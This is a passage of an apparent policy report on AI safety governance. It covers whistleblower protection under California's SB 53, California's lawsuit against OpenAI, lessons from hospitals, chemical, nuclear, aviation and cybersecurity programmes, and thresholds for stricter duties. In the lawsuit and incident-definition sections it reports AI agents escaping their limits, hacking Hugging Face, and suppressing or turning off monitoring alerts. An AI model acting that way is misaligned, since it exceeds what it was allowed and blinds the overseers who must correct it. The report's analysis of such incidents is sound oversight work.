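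The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used unapproved apps to discuss their work with outsiders. The researchers' account would become much more credible if OpenAI usually warned those employees, and OpenAI's account would if it usually dismissed them. The members of Congress asked what the three had shared, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

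Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff, because those staff can't see the evidence either. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but even a moderate change could matter. If five employees know about a flaw and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 3%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 59%.

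Clear rules on what staff can tell evaluators would help. Under Anthropic's October agreement with METR, employees are to share information except in listed categories, which include model architectures. An employee can follow that rule without guessing what a security team will later consider a breach of trust. It would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, because the three researchers were worried about the design of future models, which the rule excludes.

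### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but only if they report them to particular people. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules.

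An outside research group such as Redwood or METR is not on the list. The law could protect an OpenAI employee who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model, but it would not cover the same warning to Redwood. The high threshold is also a problem for concerns like Balesni's. A proposal for the whole industry to avoid opaque designs is about future models, so a court might well decide that it doesn't describe a specific danger.

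Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company has to update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives the board some of the evidence it needs, but quarterly reports can arrive too late to inform a decision about releasing a model. OpenAI already has several bodies that could receive a warning. The dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to its board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. It would be more informative to know which of these can stop a release, and whether any has done so against the chief executive's wishes.

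### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. He blames the company's culture, which he says puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

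Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

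Pusateri's comparison is somewhat persuasive because agents at Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped their limits in 2026. Those companies have different leaders, so a culture peculiar to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits took a similar view of the industry when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier. They argue that none of the companies can adequately control its systems, and they want development to stop.

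OpenAI's culture may still explain why its failures were so large or lasted so long. If the court obtains records showing that executives overruled staff who warned them, in order to save time, that would support Bonta's explanation much better than the attack does. If the records show that the monitoring team never noticed the signs, the cause might have been poor tools or too few staff, though executives also decide how much to spend on those.

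Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is much higher than the number of incidents the company has publicly described, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defined a loss of control and how many tests it ran. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide such details. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

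The lawsuit could affect how much other developers disclose. Bonta uses OpenAI's publications against it, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A lawyer at another developer might therefore advise publishing less. But Bonta's complaint is also about secrecy, so a company that says nothing to regulators also takes a legal risk.

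### What research on safety climate adds

Lawsuits and leaks are a poor way to compare companies' cultures, because they mostly concern companies where something has already gone wrong. Researchers in other industries instead ask workers how seriously their managers take safety and compare the answers with accident records. They call workers' shared view of this the *safety climate*.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies to compare personal factors, such as workers' attitudes and knowledge, with features of the workplace. It found that a work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that the part of safety climate that most reliably predicted injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.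 This supports the idea that leaders matter and that their employees' view of them is worth measuring.

Beus and colleagues also found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Workers think less of their managers after a colleague gets hurt, so some of the association between a bad climate and accidents arises because accidents worsen the climate. A survey of OpenAI's staff in October 2026 would partly have measured their reaction to the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals.

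Such associations also leave a lot unexplained. In Howell and colleagues' study of English hospitals, whether staff felt encouraged to report accounted for only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates. AI companies could also differ from hospitals or factories. For example, an AI researcher who skips a check mostly puts strangers at risk, whereas a worker who ignores a safety rule on a building site may get hurt.

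The July letter on pacing gives a rough idea of opinion inside AI companies. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would put the total at about 14,000 to 17,000. Readers can infer little from it about the other 90%, who may have disagreed, feared the consequences of signing or never seen it. The letter also concerns the speed of the whole industry, so someone could sign it while thinking their own managers handle safety well.

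An anonymous survey with the same questions at every developer would be more useful, especially if an outside organisation ran it. It could ask about events as well as opinions, such as whether a safety concern delayed a launch in the past year and what happened to the person who raised it. Researchers would then need to compare the answers with incidents in the following year to avoid the problem Beus and colleagues identified.

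### Short lines of authority in small companies

In a start-up with 30 employees, an engineer who finds a flaw can tell the founder the same afternoon, and the founder can stop the launch without calling a meeting. At a company of Google's size, the same finding may pass through several managers, any of whom can soften it. But if the start-up's founder ignores the engineer, there may be nobody else to appeal to.

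The invented figures below compare three ways of deciding whether to delay a model. Each decision-maker judges independently, with a 60% chance of wanting to delay a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wanting to delay a safe one.

| Who can delay the launch | Chance of delaying a dangerous model | Chance of needlessly delaying a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three executives | 94% | 27% |
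| Three executives, only if all agree | 22% | 0.1% |

The founder does worse than three executives who can each stop a launch, but much better than three who must all agree to stop one. A large company can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a small one, depending on how it divides authority. Having several people helps less if they all read the same summary or depend on the same chief executive for their jobs, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

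The number of employees is a poor guide to how concentrated authority is, because large companies may also have one person who can overrule everyone else. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, while several people share control of Anthropic, which is a fraction of Meta's size.

Money probably limits a small company's founder more than a lack of colleagues does. When Arcee staked much of its cash on a single training run, a long delay could have threatened the company, however sincerely its leaders cared about safety. Meta, by contrast, could delay a Muse model and keep earning advertising revenue.

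Employees of small companies are also harder to protect. If only three people at a start-up worked on the flawed part of a model, the founder can easily guess who sent an anonymous complaint about it. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel only at large developers, and a start-up would gain little from adding one. An outside contact who could raise the issue without revealing how they learned of it would help more, although the founder might still work out who had talked.

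## What other industries found when practices spread

Most shared AI safety practices have been tried by only a handful of developers, and only for a few years. Hospitals, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and airlines have used similar practices for much longer. In some cases hundreds of organisations adopted the same practice, so researchers could check whether it worked equally well everywhere. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where two practices had excellent results in early studies but much weaker evidence of benefit once they spread.

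### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Most are basic, such as checking that they have the right patient, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges afterwards. Staff also introduce themselves by name and role, because the designers wanted to improve communication as well as prevent memory lapses.

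Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in places as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

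| Hospitals | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in high-income countries | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Four in low- or middle-income countries | 11.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The fall in deaths at the richer hospitals could have been due to chance, but complications fell significantly in both groups. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, including one in Ifakara with three operating rooms and one in Manila with 39, although the fall was statistically significant at only three of the eight. The same practice therefore seems able to work in organisations with very different resources.

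However, Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so complications might have fallen anyway. Each hospital also had a local project leader, support from its managers and a full-time data collector, and the researchers visited every site. They told each local leader where the hospital was falling short, and staff could adjust the checklist to fit their routines. Each hospital tried it in at most four operating rooms. Even with this support, only 56.7% of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34.2%. Because use was so incomplete, specialists have debated whether the checklist itself or a wider change in culture caused the improvement, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

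The Canadian province of Ontario provided a much larger test, because its hospitals adopted checklists rapidly under a provincial policy. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for patients' risks, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error allowed for a fall in deaths of about a fifth, but not for anything close to the near-halving at the eight hospitals. In children's operations, the complication rate was 4.08% before adoption and 4.12% after.

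One explanation is that Ontario's surgeons weren't using the checklist properly. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' own compliance figures in an editorial published with the study. His doubt is reasonable, because a busy team can tick every box without talking to one another. But if this explanation is accepted for every disappointing result, no result could count against the checklist.

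Independent evidence of checklist use would settle the matter. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study, found incomplete use that varied by surgical specialty. This supports Leape's point about hospitals in general but can't show what happened in Ontario. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change their habits, and Ontario's patients had a lower death rate to begin with, so there was less harm to prevent.

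Scotland had better results with a national programme. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, the death rate after surgery there had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the change. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and other parts of that programme may account for some of the benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

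Later programmes put more effort into how hospitals introduce the checklist. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina in which each participating hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead it. Such a team makes the checklist more likely to succeed, but a simple comparison with other hospitals would be biased because the participating hospitals chose to join.

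AI developers would have more trouble learning from a checklist than surgeons did. Giving antibiotics on time is a proven way to prevent infection, but nobody has a list of steps proven to keep an AI agent within its limits. Haynes and colleagues could also count complications in thousands of patients within a year. A single AI company has far fewer serious incidents, and its agents may change before it has recorded enough incidents to see a trend.

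### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often insert a *central line*, a tube into a large vein, which can let bacteria into the blood. Hospitals in Michigan tried to prevent these infections with five well-tested practices, including washing hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Units kept the supplies together on a cart and received regular figures on their infections. Clinicians who weren't following the checklist had to stop, according to MDedge's *Intervention cut central catheter related infections*.

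*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 intensive care units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called *Matching Michigan*.

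| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Units that reported data | 103 | 215, of which 196 were for adults |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in adult units |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 in adult units |
| Leadership | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and regular calls | Two training events, then very little |
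| Were the practices new to staff? | The checklist was | No, they had been national policy since 2007 |

England's infection rate fell by 60% and ended up almost level with Michigan's, but most of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme. English units joined in four groups, one after another, so the groups still waiting served as a rough comparison for those already taking part. Each new group started with about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as fast. If the researchers had compared only the start and the end, they would have declared the programme a success.

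The original result may still be right. Michigan had no comparison group, but a later trial elsewhere randomly assigned hospitals to the same programme, and their infections fell faster than the general trend. The English comparison was also imperfect, because units waiting to join could read the programme's advice online and may have started early.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, investigated why England saw so little extra benefit. They spent about 910 hours watching staff in 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 people. Of those 17 units, the programme transformed one and boosted existing work in five. Staff in the other 11 credited it with little beyond a new system for collecting data.

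Staff in the transformed unit had believed their infection rate was acceptable until they measured it. A young senior doctor then built a team that included nurses and other doctors. The unit chose confident nurses to watch each insertion and interrupt if something was wrong. It applied the same rule to senior doctors so that junior staff could see them being corrected too. The infection rate fell to zero. The unit's earlier attempts had failed, so the programme gave it tools it lacked.

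In the 11 units where little changed, many staff thought they had already solved the problem. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some staff were right, but others dismissed evidence of high infection rates as bad data, or relied on low figures that weren't always accurate enough to show that they needn't change. Government campaigns against infection had also led some staff to expect that officials would use the data to judge or shame them, despite assurances that it was only for learning.

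Only eight of the 17 units understood that they were meant to use the checklist during an insertion, not fill it in afterwards, and only two always used it that way. Yet basic hygiene was mostly good, even in the two units outside the programme. A unit could ignore much of the programme and still be safe because it had learned the same practices elsewhere. By the standards applied earlier to AI companies, nearly every English unit adopted the programme, far fewer implemented all of it, and its separate effect was hard to find.

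Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that England copied the parts of Michigan's programme but not what made them work. In Michigan, staff from different units met often and came to see infections as a problem they could solve together. English units rarely met after their training, so most assumed that their own habits were normal. This fits what the researchers saw in England, but nobody had made similar observations in Michigan, so part of the comparison relies on reconstructing afterwards what happened there. The researchers also saw each unit only briefly and couldn't verify its infection rates.

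Size seems to have mattered less than leadership. The fall in infections was not significantly linked to the type of hospital or the number of catheter-days. Units that attended both training events sent in more complete data, but their infection rates were no lower, which suggests that attendance is a poor measure of a programme's success.

Small units had more trouble learning from their own results. The average English unit had about 177 catheter-days a month and, at the programme's overall rate of 2.01 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, could expect 0.36 infections. If infections occurred at random, the average unit would have none in about 70% of months, and a unit half that size would have none in about 84%. A small unit could therefore go months without an infection and not know whether it was careful or lucky. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*,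 England later set up a national surveillance system, partly because units had detected and reported infections so differently.

Intensive care units have more in common with one another than AI developers do. Their doctors and nurses have similar training, treat similar patients and gain nothing when another hospital's patients get infections. Companies that compete for customers would find it harder to build the same sense of common cause.

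### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Chemical companies have more obvious commercial reasons to do the minimum. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public came to distrust the whole industry. In October 1989 its main US trade association created a programme called *Responsible Care*. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes when citizens and governments think an industry can't control itself.

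Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required each company to have a waste-reduction plan but let it decide how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

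King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the US government. They covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, which included three years before the programme started. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large factories naturally emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so they also estimated what a typical facility of the same size and type would emit in the same year:

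relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company therefore improved its relative score only if it became cleaner faster than similar companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that members did so. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. They therefore advise caution about claiming that membership made companies worse, but are more confident that it didn't help.

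The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. They also polluted more than similar companies. A heavy polluter had more to gain from joining, because membership made it look like the other members. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", which works only as long as outsiders can't easily tell which members are carrying out the practices they agreed to. Among AI developers, the selection effect may have run the other way, with more careful companies signing the White House commitments first.

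The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the study period. Non-members began reducing their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. The association could still have truthfully pointed to large reductions across the industry. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

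Their measure had limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered areas that emissions don't measure, such as preventing accidents and preparing for emergencies, so members may have improved in those areas.

Later reforms addressed some of these weaknesses. By 2002, the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outside parties had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care improve. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often use third parties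 to check compliance, and give members a way to change the rules.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) distinguishes *adverse selection*, in which poor performers join an association to hide among better ones, from *moral hazard*, in which members sign up and then neglect the work. An audit can reveal both, but members need a reason to care about the result. The threat of expulsion gives them one if they value membership and the association is willing to lose a member. A large company may be harder to expel than a small one, because the association would lose more money and influence. Competition law can also limit how far rivals may punish one another.

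King's conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the emissions study, because programmes with outside audits may also operate under stricter governments or have more willing members. A result from one country may also not apply in another, because Responsible Care's rules vary widely. In many countries, the national chemical association doesn't require its members to take part, as *Voluntary Codes* notes.

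This case is worrying for AI companies because they also share a reputation and could use membership of a respected body to look safer. King and Lenox could discover the problem only because US law made chemical plants publish comparable figures for ten years. AI developers publish nothing similar, so a programme that failed in the same way might look successful for much longer.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

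US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other plants, who can recognise poor practice. The team reports its findings confidentially to the plant's managers and gives the plant a rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a bad rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also raise the company's insurance premiums.

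A company that still refused to improve would have to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered one shutdown as a result. INPO kept most of its findings private, but its members knew it might share them with the commission.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compare it with Responsible Care and suggest that INPO worked better because the regulator kept companies from joining and doing nothing. They also mention that INPO had fewer companies to manage and that regulation reduced economic competition between them.

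This explanation is convincing, but nobody can test it the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because every company that operates a US nuclear plant belongs to INPO. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so the plants might have become safer without INPO. Peer review, embarrassment, insurance and the regulator acted together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

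Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety, because a serious accident at one plant might turn the public and the government against all of them. An AI incident could have the same effect, but it could also send the offending company's customers to a rival. US utilities had little to gain this way when INPO began, because most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices.

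### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

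The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA still collects them through the *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts read the report, remove the names and warn whoever can fix the hazard. They also send back a dated slip that the reporter can use to prove they filed.

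That slip can save a pilot from a fine or suspension. The FAA will usually waive the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days and had no other recent violations. The agency can still record the violation. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The protection is narrow, but it covers the near misses that would otherwise be easiest to hide.

The change of recipient in 1976 suggests that trust matters, but it came with protection from punishment, so we can't tell which persuaded pilots to report. Howell and colleagues found a weak link between punishment and low reporting in English hospitals, which offers some support for protection. It is harder still to tell how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved since 1976, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem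 is.

Aviation regulators have also had to adapt their rules for very small operators. Large US airlines must run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the measures work. In 2024 the FAA extended this duty to charter and air-tour operators. If one person does all the work, the FAA drops some requirements that only make sense for an operator with employees, such as a system for staff to report hazards, but that person must still identify and control the risks. Most of the newly covered operators have until May 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know whether the reduced requirements work.

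Pilots have a stronger personal reason to report hazards than most AI engineers, because they could die in the next accident. The legal promise made to pilots is also simpler, because it protects an individual from one regulator, whereas an AI company may have to answer to several governments and to its customers in court. Pilots' reports are also easier to anonymise, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots.

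### Cybersecurity and its smaller members

Companies in banking, energy, health care and other sectors exchange warnings about attacks through *information sharing and analysis centres*, which the US government began to encourage in 1998. A bank might report the address of a server that attacked it. The centre can remove the bank's name and send the address to other members, who then block it. The Frontier Model Forum does something similar with jailbreaks, but a centre may have thousands of members of very different sizes.

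A small member can benefit without contributing much, because one large bank's warning can protect hundreds of small ones. But a warning is less useful to a company with nobody to read it. A large bank's security team may want a stream of technical data, while a small credit union may need a short message telling it which setting to change. A small member also sees fewer attacks and may not recognise a new one, so it isn't necessarily free-riding when it shares nothing.

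Money affects who can take part. The centre for US state and local governments offered free membership for years because the federal government helped pay for it. That funding ended in September 2025, and the centre began to charge fees, which are hardest for small towns to afford.

The evidence that small members benefit is much weaker than the evidence from hospitals. A centre can count its members and messages, but those counts don't measure whether small companies blocked attacks they would otherwise have suffered. The economic models discussed earlier predict that large companies gain more from sharing, but they leave out much of what a centre could do to help smaller ones. A better test would give randomly chosen small members practical help with each warning, then compare how quickly they and the other small members fixed the weakness.

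### Which factors have the best evidence

The cases suggest six factors that could explain why a practice works in some organisations and not in others. The table lists them roughly by strength of evidence.

| Factor | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff really use the practice | Michigan's methods beat the general trend in a randomised trial | Many studies rely on self-reported use | Fairly strong |
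| Local adaptation and leadership | Dixon-Woods and colleagues' observations in 17 participating units | No trial of adaptation on its own | Moderate |
| Sanctions and outside checks | Responsible Care without them, compared with INPO | Two industries that differ in many other ways | Moderate to weak |
| Protection for those who report | Aviation and surveys of English hospital staff | More reports don't prove less harm | Moderate for reporting, weak for harm |
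| A recipient that people trust | NASA's role in aviation and distrust of England's government campaigns | Usually comes together with protection | Moderate to weak for reporting, weak for harm |
| Shared fate | Nuclear power | One industry, and a counterexample in chemicals | Weak |

Real use comes first because it has the only randomised evidence and it is hard to see how a practice could work without it. But a company may not need the practice if it reaches the same standard another way, as many English intensive care units did. Adaptation comes next, although it can go too far. Haynes and colleagues let hospitals change how they fitted the checklist into their work, but some English units completed it as a form afterwards, when it could no longer prevent a mistake.

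The effect of sanctions may depend on what people expect to be punished for. Responsible Care suffered from having no sanctions, whereas INPO's members risked trouble if they refused to fix known faults. But in England, fear of punishment made some staff less willing to engage, because they thought honest figures would count against them. Aviation protects a pilot who promptly reports a mistake but not one who breaks a rule on purpose. This interpretation fits these cases, but no study has tested it directly.

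Shared fate has the weakest support, even though people often cite it to explain the nuclear industry's success. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and they created Responsible Care because they feared for it. That fear made companies join, but it apparently didn't make them reduce pollution faster. A common threat may therefore help start a practice without ensuring that anyone carries it out.

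AI developers compete more directly than hospitals or nuclear plants, so peer pressure and open discussion of mistakes may work less well for them. Chemical companies are probably the closest match, since many also compete for customers. Their programme had the least encouraging results.

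## How to design a practice that holds across companies

Responsible Care let chemical companies decide how much to improve, and many English intensive care units filled in a safety checklist after the procedure it was meant to guide. Both programmes left open something their success depended on. But a practice that fixes every detail will suit only companies like those its designers had in mind. Designers of a shared practice for AI developers have to choose which parts must be the same everywhere, and each choice has drawbacks.

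### What to fix and what to leave open

A part of a practice belongs in the fixed core if a company could defeat the practice's purpose by changing that part. The table shows how this might work for incident reports and outside tests.

| Part | Same for every company | Each company decides | Main cost of fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Which events count, what an entry contains, the deadline | Software, and who writes the entry | Small companies do paperwork for rare events |
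| Access | Evaluators test the version in use, with filters off, and read records of what agents did | Number of tests, length of the visit | Companies expose trade secrets |
| Results | The board, an executive who can delay a launch and a shared outside body all see them | Format and internal route | Bad news may leak or end up in court |
| Repairs | Someone outside retests each serious fix | How engineers fix the fault | Launches may slip |

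The definition of an incident matters most. One starting point is the voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The guidance defines a *control incident* as AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Near misses count too if they carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition suits companies of any size because it depends on what the agent did, not on how many people it hurt. It would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, which California's definition missed.

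Two words in it still let companies avoid reporting. A company could decide that an embarrassing event wasn't "significant". And "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker made the agent do, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. That exclusion makes sense for studying how agents misbehave, but a company may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. A shared log could let companies record an event at once and classify its cause later, though some entries would turn out to be ordinary cyberattacks.

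Staffing, tools and depth can vary more safely. A company that runs a million agents needs automatic monitoring, while a start-up that runs twenty can read their records by hand. But these differences make results harder to compare. If evaluators find ten flaws in four months at one developer and two flaws in a week at another, the second may well be less safe. Evaluators should publish how much time and access they had along with what they found.

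### Who should face stricter duties

Every developer could keep a basic log, but a full evaluation before each release would be excessive for most of them, so something has to trigger the stricter duties. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Each of the four obvious triggers would cover some developers it should exempt and miss others it should cover.

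| Trigger | Main advantage | A developer it could miss | A developer it could burden needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Company accounts already record it | A laboratory with $5 billion from investors, a frontier model and no sales | A supermarket chain that trains a small model to answer customers |
| Training computation | The developer knows it before release | A company that cheaply copies a stronger model's abilities | A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's very large model |
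| Measured capability | It is closest to the actual danger | A company that tests its model half-heartedly | A start-up that sells a strong hacking tool only to a few vetted defenders |
| Scale of deployment | It reflects how many people a fault can reach | A company that runs powerful agents only internally | A homework app with 50 million users and a weak model |

Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is. A threshold based on computation is easy to check but goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, so it would fall below California's threshold while being just as capable. Lowering the threshold would catch it, but would also catch many harmless models.

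Developers already use measured capability to trigger safeguards. METR noted in 2024 that every safety framework it studied relied on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that recent models had crossed such thresholds and triggered stronger protections under their developers' own rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also chose models by capability in its first year, concentrating on those likely to match or beat the best available. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that the science behind such tests is changing rapidly. A capability trigger is also circular, because a company has to test its model to learn whether the testing requirement applies.

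Scale of deployment is the weakest trigger on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the number of customers using them was irrelevant. Also, an open-weight developer doesn't know how many people run its model.

Combining the triggers would avoid some of these mistakes. Suppose 40 developers each release one model a year and a full evaluation costs $2 million, the price assumed earlier. Evaluating all 40 models would cost $80 million. A low computing threshold might select 15 models for a $50,000 screening test, and six of those might score high enough to need the full evaluation. Screening five of the other 25 at random could catch a cheap copy of a dangerous model. This would cost $13 million in total. Who pays could depend on revenue, and how quickly a company must warn its users could depend on how widely its model is deployed. But such a scheme is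 harder to explain than a single threshold, and whoever sets the passing score has a lot of power over the industry.

### How the EU's code treats smaller companies

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to models with systemic risk, regardless of company size. But small and medium-sized companies, and the next size up, should be able to comply in simpler ways, such as being exempt from some reporting commitments. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with evaluations. The AI Act's own duty to report serious incidents still applies to them.

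A company of any size can also go without an independent evaluator if it searched early and could not find a qualified one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the model is safe enough. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want an evaluator may not search very hard.

The relief for small companies probably helps few of them at present, since a company that can afford to train a model above the EU's threshold is rarely small. It still sets a useful precedent, provided that it reduces only paperwork. Testing requirements should stay the same, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

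Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the full code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to demonstrate compliance another way. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Several much smaller companies were, but most had no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter did not yet apply to them.

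### Helping weak participants and checking strong ones

Some safety work takes as much effort at a small developer as at a large one, and a small developer mostly needs someone else to do that work. A template, for example, saves it from designing its own incident log, although staff can fill one in without thinking. The AI Security Institute offers a free playbook for building evaluations, with open-source code where available, intended for anyone from a single researcher to a whole organisation. Researchers can adopt one component without the rest, which suits a start-up, but they still need time to learn it.

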